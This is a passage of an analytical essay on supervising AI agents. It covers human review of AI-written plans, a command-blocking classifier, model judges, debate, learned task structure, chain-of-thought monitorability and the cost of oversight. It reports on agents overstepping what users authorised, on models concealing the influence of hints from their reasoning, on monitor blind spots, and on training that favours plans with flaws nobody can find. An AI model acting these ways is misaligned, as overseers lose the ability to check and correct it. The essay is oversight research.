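| Plan a trip (good plan) | 75–85% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% → 3–22% |

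In the two groups that could not edit the plans, an average of 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the good ones. The high figures for the good plans therefore don't show good judgement, because someone who trusts every plan is always right about the good ones. Across all the groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.06.

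Editing clearly improved one plan. In another, the user had asked to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into a single step. The software turned each step into one action, so it lost a transaction. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and a tutorial had explained the rule, but the plan's average score barely rose and at most 13% of the results were correct. Editing made all three good plans worse, and for the alarm plan it also led to significantly fewer correct results.

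Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. This may be how good plans lost details they needed. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but admitted that a couple had needed another look.

Current models would write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, although the remaining flaws might be harder to spot. The currency flaw was peculiar to this software, and a programmer reviewing a plan for her own project would know far more about it than these participants knew about the assistant. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the effects of risk and plan quality are hard to separate. The study is therefore weak evidence about expert reviewers, but it shows that giving people control over a plan doesn't make them good judges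 of it.

In the trip task, the plan was perfect but very few results were correct, because the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request during the run. Nobody could have seen this mistake in the plan. When participants could check each action, correct results rose from 6% to 23% in the groups that couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% in those that could. Most people still missed the mistake, but more caught it once they had an itinerary to compare with the request.

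### Questions that make people examine a plan

People might judge plans better if something made them stop and think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 participants, who reviewed AI output for five writing tasks. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers put an error in each of three plans: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a plan for reorganising council minutes, and irrelevant steps in a plan for summarising a news article. Each error carried over into the draft.

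Before giving their final feedback, one group answered questions about assumptions, picking a step and saying what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A second group answered what-if questions, naming the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The researchers then checked whether each person's written feedback identified the planted error or, if there was none, correctly accepted the output.

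In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant described how the assumptions questions had helped. The participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, then went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the source material. This flaw was in the plan itself, and an overseer might catch one like it before a run.

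In the simple comparisons, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both sets of questions, the group with none, and the what-if group. Only the difference between the assumptions and what-if groups was statistically significant, so these results do not show that any of the questions worked better than no questions.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a regression, which adjusts for differences between participants and between tasks. It gives the opposite order:

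| Questions | Rank in simple comparison | Accuracy in regression |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% |

The adjustment should not have reversed the ranking, because everyone did the same five tasks and the researchers assigned people to groups in rotation. Participants also did better on the tasks with planted errors in the regression, but worse in the simple comparison. Both reversals would make sense if the regression had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. Subtracting each adjusted figure from 100% gives 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, which is the same order as in the simple comparison.

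This explanation is only a guess, as Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and do not mention a coding error. If it is right, the assumptions questions raised accuracy substantially compared with no questions, but if the regression is correct as printed, they made people much worse at judging the output. Someone would have to check the data before a developer could rely on the paper's recommendation to use the questions.

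Even if the results are read favourably, the participants' task was easier than approving a plan before a run, because they could see the finished draft. In the interviews, five of the 12 people looked at the draft first and four looked at the plan first.

### What a rejection rate can show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), users of the coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. This suggests that they review plans more critically than permission requests, which they tend to approve without much thought.

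It does not reveal how many flawed plans they caught. Let $q$ be the share of plans that are flawed, $d$ the share of flawed plans that users reject, and $f$ the share of sound plans that they reject. The overall rejection rate is then

$$r=q\,d+(1-q)\,f$$

Anthropic reports $r=0.39$, but an overseer's skill depends on $d$ and $f$, which $r$ alone does not determine. If 20% of plans are flawed, users could produce that rejection rate by rejecting every flawed plan and about 24% of the sound ones. They could also produce it by rejecting 39% of each, in which case their decisions would be unrelated to plan quality, or by accepting every flawed plan and rejecting about half of the sound ones.

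Users also have good reasons to reject a sound plan. They may have changed their minds, want a smaller change, or dislike a library the plan would use. It is also normal to reject a first draft in order to get a revised one. The low rejection rate for permissions is equally ambiguous, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic also had an interest in these figures. The post announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve individual actions and would instead have them checked by a classifier, a model that sorts actions into ones to allow and ones to block. The contrast between 39% and 3% supports that decision because it implies that users lose little when the permission requests disappear. The figures may still be accurate, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and outsiders can't examine the plans behind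 them.

### A classifier and a dangerous command

Measuring detection requires cases with a known right answer, so Anthropic created some for commands. It hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, and did worse as sessions went on. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

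The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier let through, and both missed the remaining 110, so adding these testers to the classifier would have stopped very few more commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

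The earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic warned that the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

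A dangerous command is easier to judge than a flawed plan. The command specifies exactly what will happen, and the danger is often visible in the text, such as deleting remote storage or sending a password to an outside address. Anthropic could therefore write more than twenty rules for what to block. A plan may contain no dangerous step and still fail because something is missing, like the step that Ghosh and colleagues removed from the council minutes plan. No general list of rules can specify what every plan should contain.

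The classifier also only has to decide whether an action is harmful and whether the user authorised it, not whether the action will help finish the task. It would rightly allow a useless search for iron trials, but an overseer who approves a plan built on such searches has made a mistake.

Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When engineers let the classifier read those messages and the results of the agent's tools, it did worse on their set of overreaching actions. The overseer of a plan can't have this protection, because the plan is the agent's description of what it intends to do.

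### Models as judges of plans

Several groups have asked language models to judge plans. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used separate model judges for different parts of an agent's work, such as its plan and its choice of tools. Together, the judges found 95% of the errors that people had marked in a research agent's recorded runs, while a single judge looking for every kind of error found at most 55%.

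Plan quality was one of the hard things to judge. The judge responsible for it found 52.4% of the relevant errors with handwritten instructions, and 76.2% after an automated method rewrote those instructions. Those percentages would fit a sample of only 21 errors, so they may be quite imprecise. The plan judge was also the least consistent when it scored the same run again. Its agreement score was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement, though another round of automated rewriting raised this to 0.81.

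These judges had an advantage over someone approving a plan, because they read a record of the run and could see what happened next. The study of declared plans by Oota and colleagues, discussed in the last section, comes closer to testing approval itself. Their judge sees the goal, the available tools and the initial plan, and is told not to use the results. MONA's overseer would have to work the same way.

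*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) shows more clearly how much worse a judge does without a correct answer to consult. Its best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of 720 samples when it had reference answers and on 80.8% when it didn't, so disagreements more than doubled. Someone overseeing a new task, such as moving this particular payment system, also has no reference answer, since nobody would need to approve a new plan if a correct one already existed.

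*Harness Handbook* (2026) describes a partial way around this for plans to change an agent's code. Before scoring the plans, the judge reads the request and the original code and writes its own answer key, which lists the places a correct change must touch and those a planner might overlook. Because the key is already written, a persuasive plan can't influence it, and the list makes missing steps easier to notice. But the quality of the key depends on how well the judge understands the code, and a judge that can write a reliable key has done much of the planning itself.

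*AdaPlanBench* (2026) is more encouraging. Three model judges scored plans on set criteria, and their average scores were close to those of human annotators. This helps anyone who wants a cheaper substitute for human ratings, but it doesn't establish that the ratings are correct. He and colleagues' participants trusted nearly everything, so a judge that did the same would have agreed with them.

An overseer may not be able to rely on the executor to notice a bad plan that she missed, because a plan can strongly steer the model that carries it out. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) wrote pairs of plans for customer service and office tasks that were identical except for which of two pieces of information to look up first. Switching between the plans changed how often the model chose a given piece first by 67 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.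 They did not test how well models judge plans.

The title refers to a mistake a developer could make when testing a plan's influence. In one group of tasks, a model looked up item A first 91% of the time when the plan said to, and less than 1% of the time when the plan said to start with item B. With no plan, it still chose A first 85% of the time, so a developer who compared only the 91% and 85% figures could wrongly conclude that the plan hardly matters. In a further experiment, this kind of existing preference depended largely on the order in which the records appeared.

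Following the plan did not reliably help. Over 1,080 complete runs, the success rate with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than the rate without one, and in the customer service tasks every difference could have been due to chance. An overseer therefore learns very little about whether a plan is good by seeing an agent follow it. Either order of lookups was acceptable in these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a model would follow a harmful instruction as readily, but it gives no reason to rely on the executor to catch flaws in a plan.

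### Verifiers outside the model

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models should propose plans and a more dependable external verifier should check them. They describe a loop in which the model drafts a plan, the verifier looks for errors, and the model tries again using the errors it found. For some tasks, the verifier can be an ordinary program. It needs a formal description of what must be true before each action and what the action changes. It works through the plan from the starting situation and rejects it if an action is impossible or the goal isn't met at the end.

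An earlier experiment shows why they didn't want the model to check itself. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 100 problems about stacking blocks and had it criticise its own plans until it was satisfied. It ended with 55 correct plans and had approved 38 of the 45 wrong ones. With a program as the verifier, 88 plans were correct. GPT-4's successors are much better at such problems, but the program's advantage doesn't depend on the model being weak, because any plan the program accepts is correct according to the formal description, regardless of how skilled or persuasive its author is.

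This is the only method in this section that guarantees soundness, but it works only where somebody can write the description. That is possible for blocks, which obey a handful of rules. For the question about iron supplements, the description would have to state when a set of trials justifies a conclusion, which is most of what the reader wants to find out. The description can also be wrong, in which case the verifier will approve plans that fail in practice.

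Programs can check parts of a plan even when nobody can formalise the whole. They can confirm that the files it names exist, that its costs stay within a budget, and that no step needs a result that a later step produces. Most participants apparently left the flaw in the currency plan in place, though a simple check for two transactions in one step could have caught it. He et al. had suggested that people might act as the verifier in Kambhampati's scheme, but their own results support having programs check everything they can.

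### Twenty steps and one flaw

What remains is left to a person or a model, and it may be too long to examine in full. Suppose that a plan has 20 steps, exactly one is flawed, and an overseer always recognises a flawed step when she examines it. If she examines three steps chosen at random, her chance of finding the flaw is

$$1-\frac{\binom{19}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}}=\frac{3}{20}=15\%$$

The approver would have to examine 18 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw. If she recognises a flaw only half the time, examining three steps gives her a 7.5% chance.

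Spot checks work better when flaws are common. If five of a plan's 20 steps are flawed, three random checks have about a 60% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are also better for judging a model than for judging any one of its plans. If a model puts one flaw in every 20-step plan, an overseer who checks three random steps in each of ten plans has about an 80% chance of finding at least one flaw, though she may have approved up to nine bad plans by then.

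All of this assumes that the flaw is visible in the flawed step, so an overseer with enough time could check all 20 steps and be certain of finding it. If every step looks fine when she examines it, the problem is harder, and more effort does not solve it.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after experiments at OpenAI on using debate to supervise AI. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question too hard for the judge, and each points out the other's mistakes. This is meant to make lying harder than telling the truth, because an honest debater should be able to show the judge the exact step where a false argument goes wrong.

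That fails if the honest debater can't find the false step. An argument might have 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because she reached a different one another way, but each step looks about 99% likely to be true. If she has to name a step, she will almost certainly name a correct one. The judge checks it, finds nothing wrong, and sides with her opponent.

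A judge who accepts a general complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere will reject many good arguments, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct. But if the judge demands the exact location of the mistake, he or she will accept many bad arguments.

A computer can, for example, quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose someone claims the number is prime and divides the argument into steps, each stating that the number has no factor within a certain range. Everyone can know that at least one step is false. But finding a false step means finding out where a factor lies, and for suitably chosen numbers no known method can do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The person making the argument doesn't know which step is false either, so questioning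 her more closely won't reveal it.

A plan is an argument of this kind, since it implies that its steps together will achieve the goal. A programmer reviewing a migration plan might know from experience that similar migrations usually go wrong, and still find each of its 20 steps reasonable. Ought's experiment on judging arguments one step at a time relied on people noticing an implausible step, but no step in this plan seems implausible to her. Such plans can arise without anyone intending to deceive. If a developer rewards a model whenever an overseer approves its plans, training will favour plans in which the overseer can't find a flaw, and some of those will have flaws that nobody can find.

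The problem does not depend on who wrote the decomposition. Engineers who check a workflow one step at a time could miss the same kind of flaw, but they can also run the workflow on many known cases and check the answers. An overseer approving a plan for a single task does not have results like these to consult.

### Estimating a flaw without locating it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by changing what the honest side has to do. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches a claim small enough for a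 person to judge.

Suppose the prover offers a 20-step plan, and the estimator judges that it probably contains a flaw but can't tell where. The estimator might give every step a 95% chance of being right. To win, the prover has to find a step where 95% is too high or too low, and predict which. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it has no better way to choose a step than the estimator had. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 20 were right would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the judge would learn that the plan is doubtful even though nobody had found a specific flaw.

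A prover that knows where the flaw is would have an advantage over an estimator that doesn't. The proof deals with this by assuming that the two have comparable computing power, so the estimator can learn to work out anything the prover can about the steps. It also assumes that people judge the smallest claims reliably, and it describes what happens when both models play well, which training might not achieve. The theorem doesn't show that current models would behave this way.

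The assumption that matters most for plans is stability, which means that the correct answer must have a supporting argument whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Without such an argument, an honest prover may be unable to establish a true claim. A plan in which every step must succeed is unlikely to meet this condition, because small disagreements about each step add up to a large disagreement about the whole plan. If each of 20 independent steps is 99% likely to work, the plan has an 82% chance of succeeding, but at 95% per step the chance is only 36%.

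A model could make its plans more stable by adding alternatives, so that no single step decides the outcome. It could answer the iron question from several independent groups of studies, or keep the old payment supplier working until the new one has handled some real payments. Such plans would take longer to carry out, and some tasks don't allow for alternatives. Where the method works, it gives the overseer a reason to refuse a plan, but she still can't tell the model which step to fix.

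## What can be checked when the structure was learned

An overseer who refuses a plan can at least read it first. When training or automated search produced the structure, she may have to work out what the steps are before she can judge them. Until somebody writes the steps down, she can't check adherence, because there is no stated procedure for a run to depart from. If the final score shaped every step, there was no local reward. The structure may still be sound, and the agent may perform each step correctly, but nobody has given her a reason to expect either.

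### Why jointly trained parts lose their roles

When developers train all of a system's parts together, a part's name is a poor guide to what it does, as Ought pointed out about MuZero, the game-playing program. Looking at the parts may therefore not reveal the steps the system follows. For example, the network that predicts the next state of the game could leave out half the board. If the network that suggests moves still picks good ones from that prediction, the score doesn't drop, so training doesn't penalize the omission.

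Researchers in reinforcement learning have seen a similar problem with options, which are reusable pieces of behaviour such as walking to a door. Each option has a set of situations in which the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it lasts, and a rule for when it ends. The option-critic method learns the policies and ending rules from the reward for the whole task, so no designer has to supply them. The learned options can collapse in two ways instead of forming sensible subtasks.

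In one, every option ends after a single step. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trace this to the quantity that option-critic uses to adjust the ending rule:

$$A(s,o)=Q(s,o)-\max_{o'}Q(s,o')$$

Here $Q(s,o)$ is the reward the agent expects if it runs option $o$ from situation $s$, and the second term is the reward it expects from the best option available. The difference is zero if the current option is the best one and negative otherwise, so an update can make an option more likely to end but never less likely. Ending an option also doesn't reduce the expected reward, because the agent can immediately choose the same one again. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason: an agent can solve any such task optimally with single actions, so one that only maximizes reward has no reason to keep options.

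In the other kind of collapse, one option eventually takes over the whole task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains that this happens because only the option that currently looks best in a situation gets updated. The dominant option's value of $A$ is then zero everywhere, so nothing pushes it to end. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that both kinds of collapse turn the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent may still perform well, but it no longer divides the task.

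Good performance does not rule out the collapse. Liu and Jing forced an agent to end its option after every step, and it still reached its goal faster when it had more options. It needed about 963 steps with one option and about 122 with eight, much the same as an agent that learned when to end its options. The individual options were no better, but having spares reduced the chance that all of them had settled on a bad action in the same place from 59% to 4%.

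Researchers can prevent collapse by training the ending rule on its own objective. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains it to make an option's outcome predictable, and the options remain distinct even though their policies all pursue the same reward. This small-scale example of local reward supports Ought's view that a part keeps its role if developers train it for that role.

Language models have an advantage over these agents because they learn from human writing what a search or a summary is before anyone rewards them for results. A research agent's steps may therefore keep their meaning, despite the collapse in a small grid world. Still, that collapse shows that an overseer can't infer from a high score that an agent's steps are meaningful.

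### Reading a workflow that a search produced

An overseer can check the most when the learned structure is a program. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, describe two such programs, found by Meta Agent Search and AFlow. They wanted to run these searches on questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. If each question has $K$ possible answers, and a specialist rules out a wrong one chosen at random, an estimate of the system's accuracy is

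$$\hat A=(K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2)$$

where $\hat q$ is the share of questions on which the system avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. With four possible answers, a system that guesses will avoid it 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 25%.

Using such scores, both searches found workflows that beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and classifying medical abstracts by disease. This partly answers the objection that workflow search needs somebody who knows the right answers. But Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgements from known answers, so the experiment didn't include the mistakes of real specialists.

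In the best medical workflow from Meta Agent Search, the model lists the main medical principles or mechanisms in an abstract, and a separate call then classifies the abstract using that list. AFlow's workflow writes a structured review of the abstract, produces several candidate answers from the review, and selects the most consistent one. An overseer can understand either design in a minute, test it on known cases, and reject it before anyone relies on it.

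Yin and colleagues go further and conclude that the weak labels encouraged the systems to build interpretable intermediate steps and use them as evidence. Reading the code can't establish this, because it shows only that the list of principles reaches the classifier, not that the principles are why the classifier does better. Swapping in a list from a different abstract could test this, but the case study includes no such test. It also doesn't compare these workflows with ones found using full answers, so the weak labels may not have affected the workflows' structure.

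The searches may have inherited that structure from people. One of the hand-designed methods in the comparison has a model state general principles before it answers, and another takes the most common of several answers. Meta Agent Search can start from human designs like these, and AFlow's designers supplied a ready-made step for combining answers. This would help an overseer, because people can explain why they invented those methods.

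Chance may also have shaped the workflows. Yin and colleagues ran each search with both the raw score $\hat q$ and the converted score $\hat A$, and reported the better result. On medical abstracts, the workflow from Meta Agent Search reached 61.6 using the raw score and 67.8 using the converted one. They attribute such differences to extra noise from the conversion. However, the conversion is linear, so it scales real differences as much as noise and ranks any set of workflows in the same order. The gap must come from how the size of the scores affected the search, or from luck. An overseer who asks why a workflow contains a certain step may have to accept that another search would have left it out.

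### What a record of delegation leaves out

A model trained to delegate, such as Moonshot's orchestrator, leaves a record of the subtasks it assigned. For the iron question, the record might show that one subagent collected seven trials and another checked four of them for bias. The overseer can judge whether those four checks were correct, but can't tell from the record why the other three trials went unchecked. Moonshot's training favoured an even division of work, so the orchestrator may have left them out to keep the subtasks equally short. It may instead have left them out as irrelevant, and the assignments would look the same in either case.

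Someone reading the orchestrator's instructions to its subagents can take them more or less at face value if the developers trained only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did. A subagent that doesn't change during training will keep responding to "check for bias" as it always has. If developers trained both on the final result, ordinary phrases could take on meanings between them that a human reader wouldn't recognize. Something similar happened in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, where the tone of a summary came to convey the applicant's nationality.

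### How much a chain of thought reveals

An agent's written reasoning appears to explain why it acted as it did, and it can help an overseer by being faithful or by being monitorable. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) rightly states in its title that each property needs its own evidence. For example, an agent might misdescribe how it chose its studies but still mention that it skipped the bias check, which may be all the overseer needs to know.

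*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports what reasoning models wrote when a misleading hint had influenced their answers. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's thinking acknowledged the hint. Reading the thinking as well would catch those, but in 11.8% of cases the model acknowledged the hint in neither place. Detecting the influence there would require another method, such as probes of the model's internal activity. The researchers also knew which influence to look for, but an overseer reading an ordinary run does not.

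Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* recounts. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's standard evaluations also showed a decrease, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*. OpenAI added that its concern about evasion rested largely on tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned overall. It still concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading the chain of thought.

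Lower monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, its misbehaviour may have been less visible, or both. In a note added on 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

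Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps.

Outsiders would have trouble tracking such a trend across companies. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic report faithfulness tests but conduct and report them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports. An outside team has evaluated 18 leading models, which suggests a common test is possible.

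### Finding the important decisions in a finished run

A trace can be far too long to read in full. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can direct a reviewer to the decisions that matter. Their benchmark has three sets of 100 software cases. For one set, they deleted requirements from a task document, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covered. For another, they changed five documented behaviours in each program in ways that the existing tests did not detect. The third set, which is the closest to reviewing an agent's learned habits, consists of records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model had to name that decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence.

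Sun and colleagues also tried organising the evidence first. A program, with no model involved, grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it and arranged the groups by task. In the real sessions, all eight models did better with the organised record, citing at least one correct piece of evidence 37% to 61% of the time, compared with 34% to 55% from the raw record. Three of the models did much worse on long records, averaging 67% on the shortest third of the raw records and 42% on the longest third.

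In that test, every session contained a decision worth raising. Real reviewers also need to know when there is nothing to raise, so Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions that warranted an alert and 50 that did not. The table shows how often each model raised one:

| Monitor | Record | Alert warranted | Alert not warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% |
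| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% |

Luna's high detection rate means little because Luna raised an alert about nearly every session. GLM with the organised record was the best at telling sessions that contained a decision worth raising from those that didn't. But if only one session in ten contained such a decision, most of GLM's alerts would be false. Out of 1,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 54, wrongly flag 144 and miss 46.

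Even with the organised record, these three models failed to identify or fully explain more than half of the decisions in the original 100 sessions, although the material they received contained the relevant events in every failure. A reviewer with a complete trace can therefore still miss a decision. The benchmark may even overstate the models' performance as monitors, because its answer key contains only decisions that users noticed and objected to, while overseers most need help with decisions that nobody noticed.

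Sun and colleagues also built a review procedure into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, Codex without the review chose a new classifier, which got 90 of 120 validation cases right, over a baseline that got 86. With the review, it traced the 80 examples added to the new classifier's training data, found that 8 were altered copies of validation cases, and kept the baseline. In another task, it withdrew a claim to have tested a live service, because it had received only a stored response.

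With the review, Codex told the user about the central problem in all five tasks. Without it, Codex mentioned one of the problems, and only after acting on its own assumption. These examples are promising, but the review instructions included checks for unclear objectives, changes in randomisation and budgets, and mixing of training and test data, which were largely the faults in the five tasks. A good checklist might therefore have produced much of the improvement without the organised evidence.

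### Turning learned structure into an endorsed workflow

Developers can make learned structure easier to supervise by writing it down, examining the reason for each step, and having software run the written procedure. If a search produced the structure, it is already written down. With a trained agent, somebody would have to draft the procedure from the agent's traces, which is feasible only if the agent divides similar tasks in similar ways. If an orchestrator creates new roles for every question, there is no common procedure to extract, and the overseer has to approve a plan for each run instead.

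The draft procedure might misrepresent what the agent was doing. That matters much less once software runs the procedure in place of the agent, because people can then judge the procedure itself. They would need to test it again, and it might perform worse than the agent, since the draft may leave out some of what the agent did well.

In the medical workflow, doctors could judge whether listing mechanisms is a sensible way to classify an abstract, and engineers could swap the lists to see whether the answers change. If the answers stay the same, the engineers should remove the step or find out what else it does. If the step passes both tests, people can defend it without citing the score that led to its inclusion.

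This restores adherence to the order of the steps, because software controls the sequence. People can also check whether each step is done correctly, since each now has a stated job. The procedure's soundness depends on how well people examine it, and approvers have a poor record of reviewing plans. However, they can justify spending longer on a workflow that will serve many tasks, and they can test it on cases with known answers.

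Local reward is the hardest to recover, because the search chose each prompt's wording for its effect on the final score, and reading the prompts doesn't change that. Developers would have to rewrite or retrain each step based on the quality of its own output, and then avoid tuning the whole workflow on final results again. Ought suggests that an advanced system could help enforce this itself, with one part proposing changes and another rejecting any that improve results but make a part's role less clear. It concedes that this assumes a fairly clear distinction between parts that have their own role and parts that don't.

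## How much oversight effort each source takes

With human-authored workflows, engineers do most of their oversight before the first run, when they write and test the workflow. They do more whenever a tool changes or they have to fix a fault. Someone who approves model plans spends a little time on every run. With learned task structure, people may label results or steps for training, and afterwards they read a sample of runs to see what the agent does.

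### Minutes per run

Suppose a workflow takes $A$ minutes to write and $m$ minutes of upkeep per run, while approving a plan takes $r$ minutes. Over $n$ runs, people spend

$$C_{\text{workflow}}=A+mn,\qquad C_{\text{approval}}=rn$$

The two are equal when $n=A/(r-m)$. Few measurements exist of the time it takes to write and maintain workflows, so the numbers here are illustrative. If $A=2{,}400$ (a 40-hour week in minutes) and $r=3$, the workflow takes less total time after 800 runs with no upkeep, or after 1,200 runs if $m=1$. If upkeep takes three minutes per run or more, the workflow never takes less time. A popular research tool could pass 1,200 runs in a day, but a one-off job such as the payment migration never will.

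For learned structure, let $T$ be the human time that goes into training, $a$ the share of runs that somebody audits, and $t$ the minutes per audit:

$$C_{\text{learned}}=T+a\,t\,n$$

If labelling takes 100 hours ($T=6{,}000$) and people spend half an hour auditing one run in twenty, they spend an average of 1.5 minutes per run after training. Beyond 4,000 runs, this takes less total time, including labelling, than approving every plan.

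Half an hour is a realistic estimate for auditing a run, and it may be low. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent a total of 84 hours finding the decisive mistake in each of a collection of failed agent runs. If an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same sites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. *MAADBench* (2026) gives the time as about 27.5 person-minutes per run for that collection and about 115 for another, called TRAIL. At 115 minutes per audit, auditing 3% of runs would take longer than spending three minutes reading each run's plan.

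Auditors also disagree with each other. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in debugging such systems looked for the step where each failure began. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They had an advantage over an auditor reading a random sample, because they knew that every run had failed.

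### Adding the flaws that get through

To compare the full costs, let $q$ be the share of runs with a serious flaw, $d$ the share of those flaws that the overseer catches, and $L$ the loss from each one she misses, in minutes of repair work. The expected loss over $n$ runs is

$$n\,q\,(1-d)\,L$$

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 runs with $L=600$, or ten hours of repair per flaw. All the rates are invented. The workflow fails in 1% of runs and the learned agent in 2%, and 4% of plans are flawed. A careful approver takes three minutes and catches half of the flawed plans, while an inattentive one takes 15 seconds and catches a tenth. The audits catch every flaw in the runs they cover, soon enough to prevent the loss.

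| Arrangement | Oversight (minutes) | Missed flaws | Loss (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, $m=1$ | 3,400 | 10 | 6,000 | 9,400 |
| Careful approval | 3,000 | 20 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Learned, 5% audited | 7,500 | 19 | 11,400 | 18,900 |
| Inattentive approval | 250 | 36 | 21,600 | 21,850 |

Inattentive approval takes by far the least time up front but the most overall. Different flaw rates would change the order of the other rows, but the comparison between the two approvers depends on fewer guesses. The careful approver spends 2.75 more minutes per plan and catches 1.6 more flaws per hundred plans, so she saves time overall if a missed flaw adds more than about three hours of work.

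This assumes that spending more minutes improves detection. Participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans as readily as good ones, so a reader who doesn't know what to look for might spend three minutes and still catch only a tenth of the flaws. The averages also don't show whether failures share a cause. A workflow's ten failures may well have the same one, so a single repair would fix them all.

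### Reviewers who tire

The formula treats $d$ as fixed, but $d$ can fall as an overseer makes more decisions. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the testers it hired blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

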